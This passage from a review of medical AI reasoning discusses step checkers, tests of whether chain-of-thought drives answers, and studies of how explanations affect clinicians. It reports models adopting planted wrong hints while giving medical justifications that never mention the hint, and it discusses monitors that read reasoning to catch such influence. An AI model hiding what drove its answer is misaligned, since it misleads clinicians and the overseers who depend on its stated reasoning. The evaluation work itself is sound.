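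The best evidence on how well these checkers find errors comes from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test covering 6,500 questions. The team planted 14 kinds of error in correct chains of medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones, so it rejected most steps whether they were right or wrong. GPT-5.4 caught 79.0% and accepted 74.3%. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on similar planted errors caught 75.7% and accepted 95.2%.

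That last model caught 97.5% of the wrong numbers, which a formula could often have caught too. It did worse on omissions, which leave no false sentence to detect. It caught only 68.8% of missed safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should have come before a conclusion.

### What the checks add up to

Without checks, the earlier chain of four independent stages, each right 95% of the time, was entirely right in 81% of cases. If a checker catches a share $c$ of the errors, and the system repairs every error it catches, the figure becomes

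$$P(\text{all four right}) = \bigl(1 - 0.05(1-c)\bigr)^4$$

With $c = 0.8$, this is 96%. It falls to 87% if the checker shares the model's blind spots and catches only 30% of its errors, as might well happen when the checker is a copy of the same model.

Checkers also raise false alarms. A case has 3.8 correct stages on average, so a checker that flags 10% of them raises an average of 0.38 false alarms per case. The table compares these hypothetical checkers with the rates Zheng and colleagues measured.

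| Checker | Errors caught | Correct stages flagged | All four stages right | False alarms per case | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, independent | 80% | 10% | 96% | 0.38 | 70% |
| Invented, shared blind spots | 30% | 10% | 87% | 0.38 | 86% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 60.1% | 97% | 2.28 | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 25.7% | 96% | 0.98 | 86% |
| Trained on planted errors | 75.7% | 4.8% | 95% | 0.18 | 55% |

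The three real checkers score almost the same on final accuracy, but Med-PRM raises about 12 times as many false alarms as the model trained on planted errors.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The measured rates come from chains in which about a third of the steps were wrong, and a checker may behave differently when almost every step is right. The model trained on planted errors raised an alarm in only 2.0% of error-free chains, so the table probably overstates its false alarms. But natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The calculation also assumes that repairs always work and that a false alarm never leads the system to change a correct step.

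### The person who gets the alarms

A clinician can check things that software can't. The patient may remember a blood clot that the notes don't mention, or wince when the clinician presses on her abdomen. Clinicians can also question whether the software is addressing the right problem. But they aren't a perfect standard. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, two physicians independently marked steps as right or wrong and agreed on 84.7% of them.

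They also have limited patience. With the first checker in the table, a doctor who sees 25 patients in a shift would get nine or ten false alarms and four real ones. Clinicians already override most drug-safety alerts from prescribing software, often because the warning doesn't matter for that patient. A doctor with this habit could easily dismiss the four real alarms along with the rest.

As models get more accurate, a larger share of the checker's alarms are false. If each stage were right 99% of the time, the same checker would raise slightly more false alarms but only about 0.03 real ones per case, so 93% of its alarms would be false. Making the checker less sensitive would interrupt the doctor less often, but it would also miss more errors.

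It may be better to put a simple automated check between the second model and the doctor. If the second model flags "previous clot, 2019", a program can look for the letter and drop the alarm if it finds one. If such checks removed 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones, the doctor would get about two false alarms per shift and between three and four real ones, which seems much more likely to hold the doctor's attention.

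### Costs, and when to stop

A formula takes almost no computation to run. A second model adds at least one more call per stage, and the next stage has to wait for it. Generating many chains takes far more computation. To test whether their checker could choose answers, Zheng and colleagues had three models each write 64 chains for each of 5,456 questions, then scored the chains, more than a million in all. Choosing the answer with the best-scoring chain did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by score did better than a simple vote, but by at most 1.10 percentage points, so the scoring helped little, at least on exam questions.

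The knowledge behind the checks must also be kept up to date. Yao and colleagues chose a variant for each of the 224 topics by hand, and someone would have to repeat part of that work whenever the College changed its criteria. Alu and Oluwadare count updating the library among the main obstacles to their design, along with delays and unreliable citations. If the library is outdated, a recommendation can match its source exactly and still be wrong.

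Some cases should go to a clinician without a recommendation. Yao and colleagues excluded 719 of their initial 2,513 cases (29%) because the criteria offered no guidance. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a hospital can't exclude its patients. The system would need an earlier stage that checks whether any topic applies, which Yao and colleagues suggest as future work. It should also stop when a required finding is missing from the record, or when the results of two checks conflict and neither the record nor a rule resolves the conflict.

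Repeated failure is another reason to stop. If the model has misunderstood the case and every version of a step is wrong, each retry gives the checker another chance to miss the error. A checker that catches 80% of errors has a $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, chance of accepting at least one of three wrong versions, if its misses are independent. One retry is defensible, especially if the checker can point to a specific mistake. After that, the system should hand over the case with the rejected versions and the reason for each rejection. Otherwise, the clinician might see only the version that passed.

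## Testing whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

Checks can show that a step is correct, but not that it influenced the answer. Researchers use three main experiments to test for that influence, and the man with the fever, the cough and the hazy patch on his X-ray can serve as an example.

One test is to change a step in the model's reasoning, have the model continue from the altered text, and see whether it still answers "pneumonia". A second is to change the question, for example by removing the fever from the notes, and see whether the new reasoning still mentions a fever. A third is to plant a hint, such as "the referring doctor suspects heart failure". If the model switches to heart failure, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

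Much of this work goes back to two 2023 papers, neither about medicine. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut short and paraphrased models' written reasoning to see whether the answers depended on it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues steered models towards particular answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned.

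### One word in the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the first two tests on 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical question sets. Their program could make 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question. The audit produced about 364,000 answers, including 54,000 to non-medical questions added for comparison.

In one question, the options for preventing acute mountain sickness are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the condition as acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. The program then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. The model's new reasoning began with the statement that mountain sickness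 is "also known as acute mountain sickness", and the model chose acetazolamide again.

Xu and colleagues count cases like this with what they call the Chain-Decoupling Rate:

$$\text{CDR} = P(\text{reasoning does not register the edit and the answer stays the same})$$

They calculate it for three kinds of edit that alter the clinical content: changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report"), and reversing a word for severity, as in the mountain sickness question. A program checked whether the reasoning reflected each edit by searching for the new detail. Eleven models had reasoning that could be searched, and each was given the same 965 edits, for a total of 10,615 cases.

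| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning registered the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Reasoning did not register it** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The headline rate of 72.9% is therefore based on about 3% of the audit's answers, none of them from its three closed models. For nine of the eleven models, the rate was between 68% and 96%. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but it changed its answer without registering the edit in another 52.5% of cases. It also got only 24% of the original questions right, about what guessing would achieve, so a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

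### When an unchanged answer is correct

Acetazolamide is still the most defensible of the four drugs for chronic mountain sickness, so the model was right to keep its answer. The error was that the text discussed the wrong illness.

This is typical. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both judged the original answer still defensible or the case at least ambiguous. So in most of the 72.9%, the model probably gave an acceptable answer. The rate measures how often the reasoning did not reflect a change, which matters to a doctor who relies on the text, but it is a poor measure of how often the model would harm a patient.

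It is probably too harsh even as a measure of the text. It groups reasoning that repeats the old detail, which is an error, with reasoning that mentions neither the old detail nor the new one, which may be fine. For example, if an edit changes a patient's age from 45 to 75 in a question about which nerve a broken wrist has damaged, a good doctor could explain the answer without mentioning age. Edits like this were probably common, since the program found an age or sex to change in 87% of the questions from MedQA, one of the four sets. A fairer measure would use only details the model cited in its original reasoning.

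Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that a model might process the new detail, correctly determine that it changes nothing, and leave it out of the written reasoning. To check whether their word search was missing paraphrases, they also had a language model judge the reasoning by its meaning. The rate was then 74.3%, so paraphrases don't explain the result.

The 16.6% in the table may be more worrying. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning did not reflect the edit 85% of the time (16.6 out of 19.5). Some of these changes were probably noise, because the models changed their answers almost as often after harmless edits, such as an added sentence about the patient's coffee drinking. But the two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. In one, a case that looked like sepsis was rated non-urgent after an edit to the patient's demographic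 details.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to the models a hospital would buy today. The eleven open models are small and much weaker than current ones, and all the questions were multiple choice, which requires less reasoning than an open-ended case. For the closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), Xu and colleagues stored only the letter of each answer, so the audit can't show whether the reasoning reflected the edits.

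### Changing the reasoning itself

In the other half of the audit, the program kept the question the same and edited the model's reasoning. It cut the reasoning off halfway, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and the model continued from the edited text. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Nine of the open models also answered without writing any reasoning first, and the typical model did 0.4 points better that way.

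Xu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the choice of answer. They distinguish decorative reasoning from misleading reasoning. Decorative text can still help a reader check an answer, and it doesn't necessarily misdescribe how the model reached that answer.

The edits were mild, though. The model still had the question and could rewrite the missing steps. No edit inserted a wrong diagnosis, and changing a number by a few units will rarely matter in a chain about which drug treats which disease. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

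Some of the audit's own results are hard to reconcile with calling the reasoning "decorative". Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. If the reasoning had no influence on the answers, it shouldn't have lowered the scores this much.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a much larger scale. The researchers tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text in nine languages, such as extracting diagnoses from hospital notes, and 82 of the models scored lower when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100. Weaker models tended to lose more, and in the four models the researchers examined closely, the losses grew with the length of the reasoning. The study measured accuracy, so it can't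 show whether the reasoning was faithful. Some of the loss may also come from answers formatted in ways the scoring programs couldn't read. But the results suggest that asking for reasoning often changes the answer, sometimes for the worse.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added a false sentence to medical questions, then picked 40 cases in which a small open model had adopted the false answer without mentioning the sentence in its reasoning. They cut each chain of reasoning at regular intervals, pasted the part before each cut under the same question without the false sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the false answer had to come from the pasted text.

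When the false sentence was an invented piece of clinical evidence, the model typically chose the false answer at least half the time once it had the first third of the chain, compared with about 72% of the chain when the sentence merely asserted the answer. The experiment used selected cases from one small model, and a nearly finished chain will favour its own conclusion anyway. Still, the experiment shows that written reasoning can carry an influence to the answer without mentioning its source.

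These findings are compatible if models can answer most exam questions without written reasoning. Deleting a step then does little damage because the model didn't need it, but a misleading step can still lead the model to a wrong answer. Jang and colleagues' work on predicting deaths also fits this explanation, since a one-line verdict in the reasoning was enough to determine the model's estimate. If the explanation is right, a test on easy questions will understate how much the reasoning matters in difficult cases.

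### Removing the evidence a step cites

Companies that run closed models rarely let outsiders edit the reasoning, so in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) edited the question instead. They gave 100 MedQA questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the question again. They reasoned that the answer should change if the step citing that quotation had mattered.

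The answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time, which Afolabi and colleagues read as a sign that the steps often don't drive the answer. Their example shows why this doesn't follow. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and his white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. He has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. When they blank out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, and the silver hair still points to the same disease, so a doctor would also make the same diagnosis without the deleted words.

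In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the general objection that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or the remaining text duplicates it. They rate faithfulness as the least well covered of six aspects of clinical reasoning, and the only clinical test of this kind they found was Afolabi and colleagues' study. They describe that test as removing parts of the reasoning, but it removes parts of the question.

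Afolabi and colleagues also report that the deletions helped more often than they harmed, but they compare percentages of very unequal groups. GPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. On average, a deletion spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or about 4.6 questions lost and 2.5 gained. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, 86% to 78% for Claude and 89% to 84% for Gemini. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as one point, but the eight points in its results table fit the other figures.) The cited evidence was therefore of some use to the models, but the test provides little evidence about whether the written steps were.

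### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues' hint test is more informative. They added a line to each question claiming that a particular wrong option was correct, and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning.

| Model | Right without the hint | Right with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
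| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A hint that claims to give the correct answer is close to an instruction, so it isn't very surprising that the models followed it. Two of them gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and never mentioned the hint, which is more troubling. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it just as often when it did. The program that checked for mentions looked for set phrases, so it may have missed subtler mentions.

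A weaker cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was B, the models wrongly picked B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern, but this omission isn't unfaithful if the pattern didn't influence their answers.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used cues closer to those in a patient's file, where an old mistake can pass from note to note until it looks like an established diagnosis. They added one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other it just asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4, the most capable of their three models, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the bare assertion. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the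 wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4.

They also compared the full reasoning a model writes before answering with the response the user sees. Earlier medical studies had examined the two only separately. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the full reasoning of the two open models mentioned the false sentence in at least 81% of cases. The visible responses mentioned it much less often. GPT-5.4's response left out the invented claim 52% of the time and the bare assertion 87% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues saw only responses, so the models they tested may have mentioned the hints in reasoning that only the companies could read.

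When a response doesn't mention the false sentence, the model may have ignored it or accepted it. GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer in 61% of responses that left out the assertion, but in only 2% of those that left out the invented claim, which it had usually ignored. A doctor who sees no mention of a suspicious note can't tell which happened.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then used a small language model to detect answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean cases, it caught 78% of the affected answers when it read the larger open model's full reasoning, but at most 32% when it read any model's response. The 78% is probably optimistic because they wrote the small model's instructions after studying the same data. With general instructions, it caught 46%. OpenAI's August 2026 plan for containing its next frontier model relies on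 monitors that read the full reasoning, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold their models' full reasoning from customers.

### Passing on only the record

Staging offers a partial way around the problem, provided that the handover is strict, so that the component recommending a treatment receives the record and nothing else. If $x$ is the patient's file, $r$ the record (say, "pneumonia, severe, no penicillin allergy") and $y$ the treatment, then

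$$r = g(x), \qquad y = h(r)$$

Two patients with the same record therefore get the same recommendation, apart from any randomness in the second component. This follows from the system's design, so nobody has to infer it from the model's explanation of itself. MYCIN's rule record was trustworthy for a similar reason.

The second component could still ignore an entry, for instance by recommending the same antibiotic to everyone. But that is easy to detect because four possible diagnoses, three levels of severity and an allergy that is present or absent make only 24 possible records. A hospital could run the component on each record ten times and have a pharmacist read the results, which it could never do with every possible patient file.

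The guarantee holds only if information has no other route. A free-text comment box is the most obvious leak, because the first component could use it to pass on a treatment it has already chosen. Components that share a conversation history, or that can look up the patient's file by number, have the same problem. Fixed fields with a short list of allowed values are safer, but they discard more of what the first component found.

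The reasoning inside each stage also remains unverified. If the first component wrote "heart failure" because of a wrong suggestion in a referral letter, a strict handover can make the error harder to trace, since the next component receives the diagnosis as fact. Recording the source of each entry, as in "heart failure (referral letter, no heart scan found)", would at least let the clinician check the basis for the diagnosis.

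None of these four studies tested a staged system, so there is no measurement yet of how much a strict handover helps in practice.

### An audit that a hospital could run

Most of these tests don't require access to a model's internals. Xu and colleagues list their edits in enough detail for others to reuse them, but a hospital could improve on them by using its own cases and having a clinician choose the edits.

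1. Take 100 past cases from the department that will use the system, including difficult ones, and remove anything that identifies the patients. Run each case five times without edits, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
2. In each case, have a clinician change one detail that the system's reasoning cited. Before rerunning it, the clinician writes down whether the answer should change, aiming for about half that should. Score the answer and the reasoning separately.
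3. Add an irrelevant sentence to each case, such as one about a recent dental visit. The answer should stay the same.
4. Plant a wrong diagnosis where one might really appear, such as a referral letter or an old note. Count how often the system adopts it, and how often the text on the doctor's screen mentions where it came from.
5. If the system has stages, edit the output of each stage and rerun only the next one. Then take two different patients with identical records and confirm that they get the same result.
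6. Repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompts or the databases.

The most dangerous result in step 2 is an answer that should have changed but didn't, with reasoning that still cites the old detail. Because the reasoning and the answer agree, a doctor can find the mistake only by going back to the notes. If the answer changes correctly but the reasoning doesn't mention why, the patient is safer, but staff shouldn't rely on the reasoning to explain how the system reached its answer.

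A hundred cases can reveal a common fault, but a rare one could still go undetected. Even if the system correctly handles all 50 edits that should change the answer, its true failure rate on such edits could be as high as about 6%.

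## Whether seeing the reasoning helps clinicians catch errors

An audit like this tests the software but not whether doctors notice its mistakes, and the early evidence on that was discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues had clinicians diagnose written cases with the help of AI predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model. Heat maps did not protect the clinicians from the biased model's errors.

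Written reasoning makes statements that a doctor can contradict, which a heat map does not, so it ought to help an alert reader catch errors. But few researchers have checked whether explanations of any kind help. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review that found 37 studies of explanation methods for skin-cancer images, only three of which measured the effect on people's performance or confidence. Three studies from 2026 add evidence, but their conclusions seem to conflict. In one, radiologists did best when they saw a chain of thought, which the researchers attributed to better detection of errors. In another, written explanations misled lay people but apparently not physicians. In the third, physicians were much worse at resisting a wrong answer if they thought a citation supported it.

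### Radiologists and a chain of thought

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases. Each case had a few sentences about a real patient and one or two CT or MRI images, taken from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. Chance decided whether they worked alone or saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, in a version from early 2024:

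- a bare answer, which was one diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words
- a ranked differential, which listed the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, in about 209 words
- a chain of thought, which worked step by step towards one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

| Group | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
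|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked differential | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain-of-thought group also beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

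The chain of thought showed the radiologists some reasoning and also changed some of the model's answers, so it is difficult to separate the two effects. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with a chain of thought, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer. A radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points without reading any of the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues also report how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, with separate rates for correct and incorrect diagnoses and explanations. The percentages are precise enough to work out how many cases of each kind there were, and so to combine the rates:

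| | Bare answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model got right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | 28.3% | 30.4% |

Radiologists in the bare-answer group agreed with a correct model diagnosis in 66.7% of all cases (15/20 × 88.9%). Those in the chain-of-thought group did so in 73.9% (16/20 × 92.4%). This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the two groups. About 4.4 points come from the extra case the model got right, and the other 2.8 from radiologists adopting correct diagnoses slightly more often.

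This study found no sign that the reasoning helped radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% with a bare answer. They recorded no diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some of this agreement may not be due to the advice. Of the three claims behind staged reasoning, the study therefore supports the one about the AI's accuracy better than the one about clinicians finding its errors.

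Spitzer and colleagues knew that the model's accuracy might distort the comparison and tried to correct for it in two ways. One was to keep only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. Accuracy was then 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a differential and 89.6% with a bare answer, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage. As they point out, this excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with only eight cases remaining. With accuracy that high, the model was probably right in all of them, so they offer almost no evidence about whether clinicians catch its errors.

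The other correction was a regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The chain of thought kept its advantage over the bare answer after this adjustment (P = 0.016), which is the best evidence for their interpretation, but I'm not sure how strong it is. The percentages imply that 12 of the 20 chains of thought contained an incorrect explanation, compared with five of the 20 bare answers, which had less text that could be wrong. If the radiologists mostly ignored such mistakes, the adjustment overstates the benefit of the chain of thought by correcting for a disadvantage that hardly affected the group who saw it.

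Radiologists seem to have ignored errors in the model's reasoning. When its diagnosis was right, they adopted it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% if it wasn't. Spitzer and colleagues say that the correctness of the explanation had little effect. This suggests that the radiologists didn't weigh each step and override the model when one was wrong. Perhaps they read the diagnosis, looked for the disease on the scan and only glanced at the text.

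Other adjustments also leave the advantage over a bare answer uncertain. It shrank to 2.5 points after adjusting for the radiologists' time and the length of the texts. But length depends largely on the format, so this adjustment probably removes part of the effect the study was designed to measure.

Radiologists caught the fewest errors with the ranked differential. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it 63.3% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if it wasn't, at least twice the rate for the other formats. In three of those seven cases, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so listing alternatives doesn't necessarily make doctors consider them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. They also blame a lack of reasons, although they describe each diagnosis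 on the list as having a short justification.

### An explanation written to fit the diagnosis

A chain of thought at least comes before the diagnosis, but the explanations that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* came after it. (This is not the Xu team that audited 14 models for decorative reasoning.) An image classifier chose the diagnosis. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, then received the photograph and the diagnosis, and had to explain that diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

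*Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed results below come from the December 2025 preprint.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or the written explanation.

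| Shown with the diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if they made people follow the AI more without helping them judge it better.

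Written explanations still gave the best overall result, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a diagnosis alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would raise average accuracy as long as

$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.58$$

where $p$ is the AI's accuracy. Average accuracy could therefore hide the loss even for a tool that is wrong in four cases out of ten.

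The explanations often relied on features that were ambiguous or only partly present, and rarely on invented signs. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a dysplastic naevus (a mole that looks irregular but isn't cancer) for a melanoma. The explanation was based partly on a mismatch between the two halves of the mole, which is a standard sign of melanoma but can also appear in irregular moles that aren't melanomas. Someone who knows this will give the mismatch little weight, but someone who doesn't will check the photograph, see that the mole is lopsided, and feel surer of the wrong answer.

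When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy. This may be partly because GPT-4V was instructed to write short bullet points listing only the signs it was certain of. Xu and colleagues concede that these instructions may have produced a confident tone. Explanations that also listed the evidence against the diagnosis might have done less harm.

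### Whether the physicians resisted

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to look at 12 photographs of skin diseases and type in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12. The physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and 21.5 points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues infer that expertise protected them, and Zewe gives a similar account for MIT in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

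Perhaps expertise did protect them, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. They made about 380 diagnoses with wrong advice (153 × 2.5). If they would have been right about 11.5% of those cases unaided, only 44 correct answers were at risk, and probably fewer, since cases the AI gets wrong may be hard for doctors too. Even if wrong advice had made half of those answers wrong, accuracy would have fallen by less than six points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one was also misled, but this wouldn't affect the accuracy figure. A better measure would be how often physicians typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis.

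Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as "deferential" if all their correct answers came in cases where the AI was right, and they found a larger share of such people among the students. The trouble is that this label also fits people who ignore the AI but aren't very good at the task. Suppose a doctor pays no attention to the AI and is right 11.5% of the time. With two or three wrong predictions to contend with, the chance that she gets none of those cases right is about

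$$(1-0.115)^{2.5} \approx 0.74$$

so the study would count roughly three-quarters of such doctors as deferential. The students may have deferred more, or they may just have known less dermatology.

On average, a prediction alone raised physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of the explanation, so chance could easily account for it. News accounts make the results sound more settled than this. Zewe wrote that clinicians did best with only a prediction, which is true of the averages.

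Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely when they saw written explanations. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and unlike the other explanations, written ones didn't weaken the link when the AI was wrong. This could matter a good deal, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and therefore thought harder. Only about 38 physicians saw written explanations, though, so the finding needs to be replicated. Higher confidence also isn't good in itself. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a reader study in which explanations made clinicians more confident than ordinary AI support did, but no more accurate.

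### Seeing the AI first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. Half gave their own diagnosis before seeing it. The other half saw it first, gave their own diagnosis, and then reviewed their answer with the AI's output hidden, so that everyone made two decisions per photograph.

The order did not clearly affect final accuracy. Physicians who saw the AI first were 2.0 points less accurate, with an interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher. For lay people, the difference was half a point.

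The evidence of harm is an increase in the share of deferential participants. Seeing the AI first raised that share by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance. But with 153 physicians divided among eight conditions, each condition had about 19, so 19 points is three or four people, and the "deferential" label has the problem described above. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This is sensible and also leaves a record of what the clinician thought, but their evidence for it is weak.

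### Answers with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test of Hazem Zohny's suggestion that citations may deserve more weight than a model's thinking aloud. The researchers built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from a library, which for the study's questions held 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. CORA retrieves passages, checks whether they are sufficient and, if not, rewrites the query and searches again, up to a total of three searches. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. The physicians saw the answer and those passages, but no chain of thought.

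The 46 physicians worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Their adoption of correct advice was 64.3% and their resistance to incorrect advice was 64.6%, which looks reasonably balanced until the decisions are divided by how the physicians had rated the passages:

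| Physician's rating | CORA right, physician first wrong | CORA wrong, physician first right |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports CORA's answer | Adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 (76.9%) | Kept the right answer in 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage supports it | Adopted the right answer in 17 of 50 (34.0%) | Kept the right answer in 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they were poor at telling whether the answer was right. They switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own correct answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong.

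The 92.0% in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because physicians in that row also rejected CORA's answer in 33 of the 50 cases where it was right. They were keeping their own answers more than detecting errors, and CORA was right twice as often as they were in those 75 disagreements.

The study can't establish Chanda and colleagues' claim that displaying citations made incorrect answers look well founded, because the physicians rated the citations themselves instead of being randomly assigned good or bad ones. They also gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer. Despite instructions to rate the cited passages independently, physicians may have judged them leniently if they already found the answer persuasive, or harshly if they were sure of their own answer. The ratings would then partly result from the physicians' decisions instead of causing them.

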